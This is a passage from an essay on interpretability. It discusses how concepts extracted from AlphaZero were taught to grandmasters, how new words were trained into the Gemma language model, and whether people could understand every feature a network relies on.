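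Schut and colleagues looked for the unfamiliar concepts directly. AlphaZero chooses moves using a network that evaluates positions and a search that explores how the game might continue. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that the search had explored. They then looked for a direction in activation space along which the chosen line scored higher than the worse ones at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Many directions can meet this condition, so they picked the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to give most units zero weight.

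Some of these directions represented familiar concepts, and others fitted only a single position. The researchers therefore applied two filters:

- *Teachability*: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, this training helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
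- *Novelty*: they kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters. Passing the second filter is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people, since grandmasters might understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

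Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's play in the same positions and solved a new set of puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's play | Correct afterwards |
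|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 when it is calculated across the 13 concepts in the usual way, so the gain is less certain than they report.

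The grandmasters may also have improved because the first round taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before solving the same puzzles could have tested this explanation. The researchers made this comparison when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

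It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Every part of this plan has a name in ordinary chess language. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break human principles, and they admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can learn something new from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learn a single new concept.

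### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for what machines have learned. They argue that long descriptions in existing words would not do as well, because someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time she mentioned one, and could not form words such as "houseboat". They add that new words guard against misleading labels. Calling a neuron that roughly follows the sentiment of a text "sentiment" suggests that it matches the human concept, while a new word reminds researchers that it may not.

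Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Each training example has a request containing the word, a preferred response and a worse one. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In two of their experiments, the researchers taught a human concept to Gemma, a language model from Google. In one, the concept was variety. When they repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number even after 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after 10 guesses. Adding the new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

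The third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word for *good* on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *good*, Gemma gave an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely not *good*, it refused to give a recipe, although the word had never appeared with "not" in training. Gemma scored 50 answers of each kind, and the average was 3.8 out of 5 for the *good* answers and 3.2 for the not *good* ones.

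The new word combined with "not" and "extremely" much as an ordinary adjective would. But the experiment did not uncover a feature for which people have no concept, because people already understand both gushing answers and refusals. It also doesn't show that Gemma previously used a single direction for this kind of goodness, since training created a new means of producing the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, a standard that suits conventionalists.

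### Could people understand every important feature?

A few successes do not show how much of a network people could eventually understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and people could never understand it, however good the explanation. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that people could understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, given notes, tools and as much time as they need. The strong form covers everything important for a network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. They offer no argument that the principle is true, but they think interpretability research depends on at least the weak form.

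They limit the principle to systems within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave defining this class to future work. If the class turned out to be the systems that people can explain, the principle would be true by definition. They hope for something like the result in computer science that certain simple machines can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. But someone can simulate a system without understanding it. A person with enough time could work through all of AlphaZero's calculations on paper and choose its moves without knowing why they were good.

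Wentworth gives a more everyday reason for optimism. People who have never encountered snow may have no concept of it, but they will immediately recognise it as a thing when they see it. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, they were already able to form the concept and lacked only the data. He expects people to be able to use most unfamiliar concepts in AI systems, except in systems with enough computing power to use concepts that would not fit in a human brain.

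We can test both ideas on a concept that is too large to remember. Suppose a network predicts whether a drug will work, using a feature that depends on 10,000 yes-or-no facts about a patient's genes. Half of the facts count for the feature and half against it, in no discernible pattern. The feature is present if more of the facts for it hold than of the facts against it. Suppose also that the facts are independent and that each holds in half of all patients. A doctor who remembers which way m of the facts count, and ignores the rest, will judge correctly with a probability of about

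1/2 + arcsin(√(m/10,000))/π.

| Facts the doctor remembers | Chance of a correct judgement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53% |
| 2,500 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

A newcomer can quickly learn what snow is like from any handful of it, but with this feature, a doctor who knows only half of the genetic facts is still wrong a quarter of the time. Meeting more patients would not help her notice the feature. Wentworth's exception therefore applies, and Boge's problem could remain even after she had seen thousands of examples from the network.

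The principle of explanatory optimism does better, because it allows tools. With the full list and a computer, the doctor can classify every patient correctly and find out which facts decided each case. She also understands the general rule, which takes one sentence to state. But she can't hold the feature in mind, recognise it in a patient or guess how it would interact with another one. Whether this counts as understanding depends on her purpose. It may be enough for prescribing the drug, but not for designing a better one.

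A concept can be simple even if its definition is long, though. The temperature of a gas depends on trillions of molecules, but people can measure it with a thermometer. If the 10,000 facts affect the drug by slowing down one enzyme, doctors could measure the enzyme's activity instead of checking all the facts. Doctors could name and study the condition even before anyone discovered the enzyme, just as people studied gold before they knew about protons.

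A network's ability to generalise gives some hope, but no guarantee, that such shorter descriptions exist. Forty yes-or-no facts have about a trillion possible combinations. If the right answer for each combination were independent of the others, no network could learn the answers from a million examples. So a network that predicts new cases well must have learned some regularity. But a regularity can be far shorter than a trillion answers and still be too long for a person to remember, as the rule with 10,000 facts is. If nothing like the enzyme explained that rule, the strong form of the principle would be true only if using a computer counts as understanding. The weak form could still be true if such features were rare or unimportant.

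### Inventing a concept or finding one

Conventionalists can welcome these results. Researchers chose to look for plans, to represent them as directions and to keep only those that another player could learn. Hewitt and colleagues also think a new word lasts because it is general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative, which depends on what people want to talk about. On this view, people add words to their vocabulary as they would add tools to a set. Conventionalists would be wrong only if they assumed that people's existing vocabulary is enough.

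Realists can point out that the researchers did not decide which directions would pass. According to Schut and colleagues, a student network would not improve if taught with a random direction. The concepts that passed helped the student, and seem to have helped the grandmasters, in positions they had not seen. Goodman called this projectibility, and past use cannot explain it here, because nobody had used these concepts to make predictions.

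A conventionalist may object that chess is an invention. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* treats *pawn* as a concept that people created for a purpose rather than a natural kind. The essay predicts that ordinary concepts such as *dog* will change little as AI systems improve, but that new concepts will emerge in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people's own concepts have changed most. The objection shows that a chess concept is not a natural kind in the way that gold is, but once people have fixed the rules, they can't choose which moves win. The bishop manoeuvre worked because of the pawn it provoked, and it would have worked even if no chess player had ever noticed it.

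This supports realism about the patterns that concepts track, but not the view that only one set of concepts is correct. Schut and colleagues looked for one direction per plan, although they accept that a plan may involve several concepts and that some concepts may not correspond to a direction. Someone who divided the same plans differently might also find concepts that grandmasters could learn. A pluralist would expect this and count both sets as real if each helped players with new positions.
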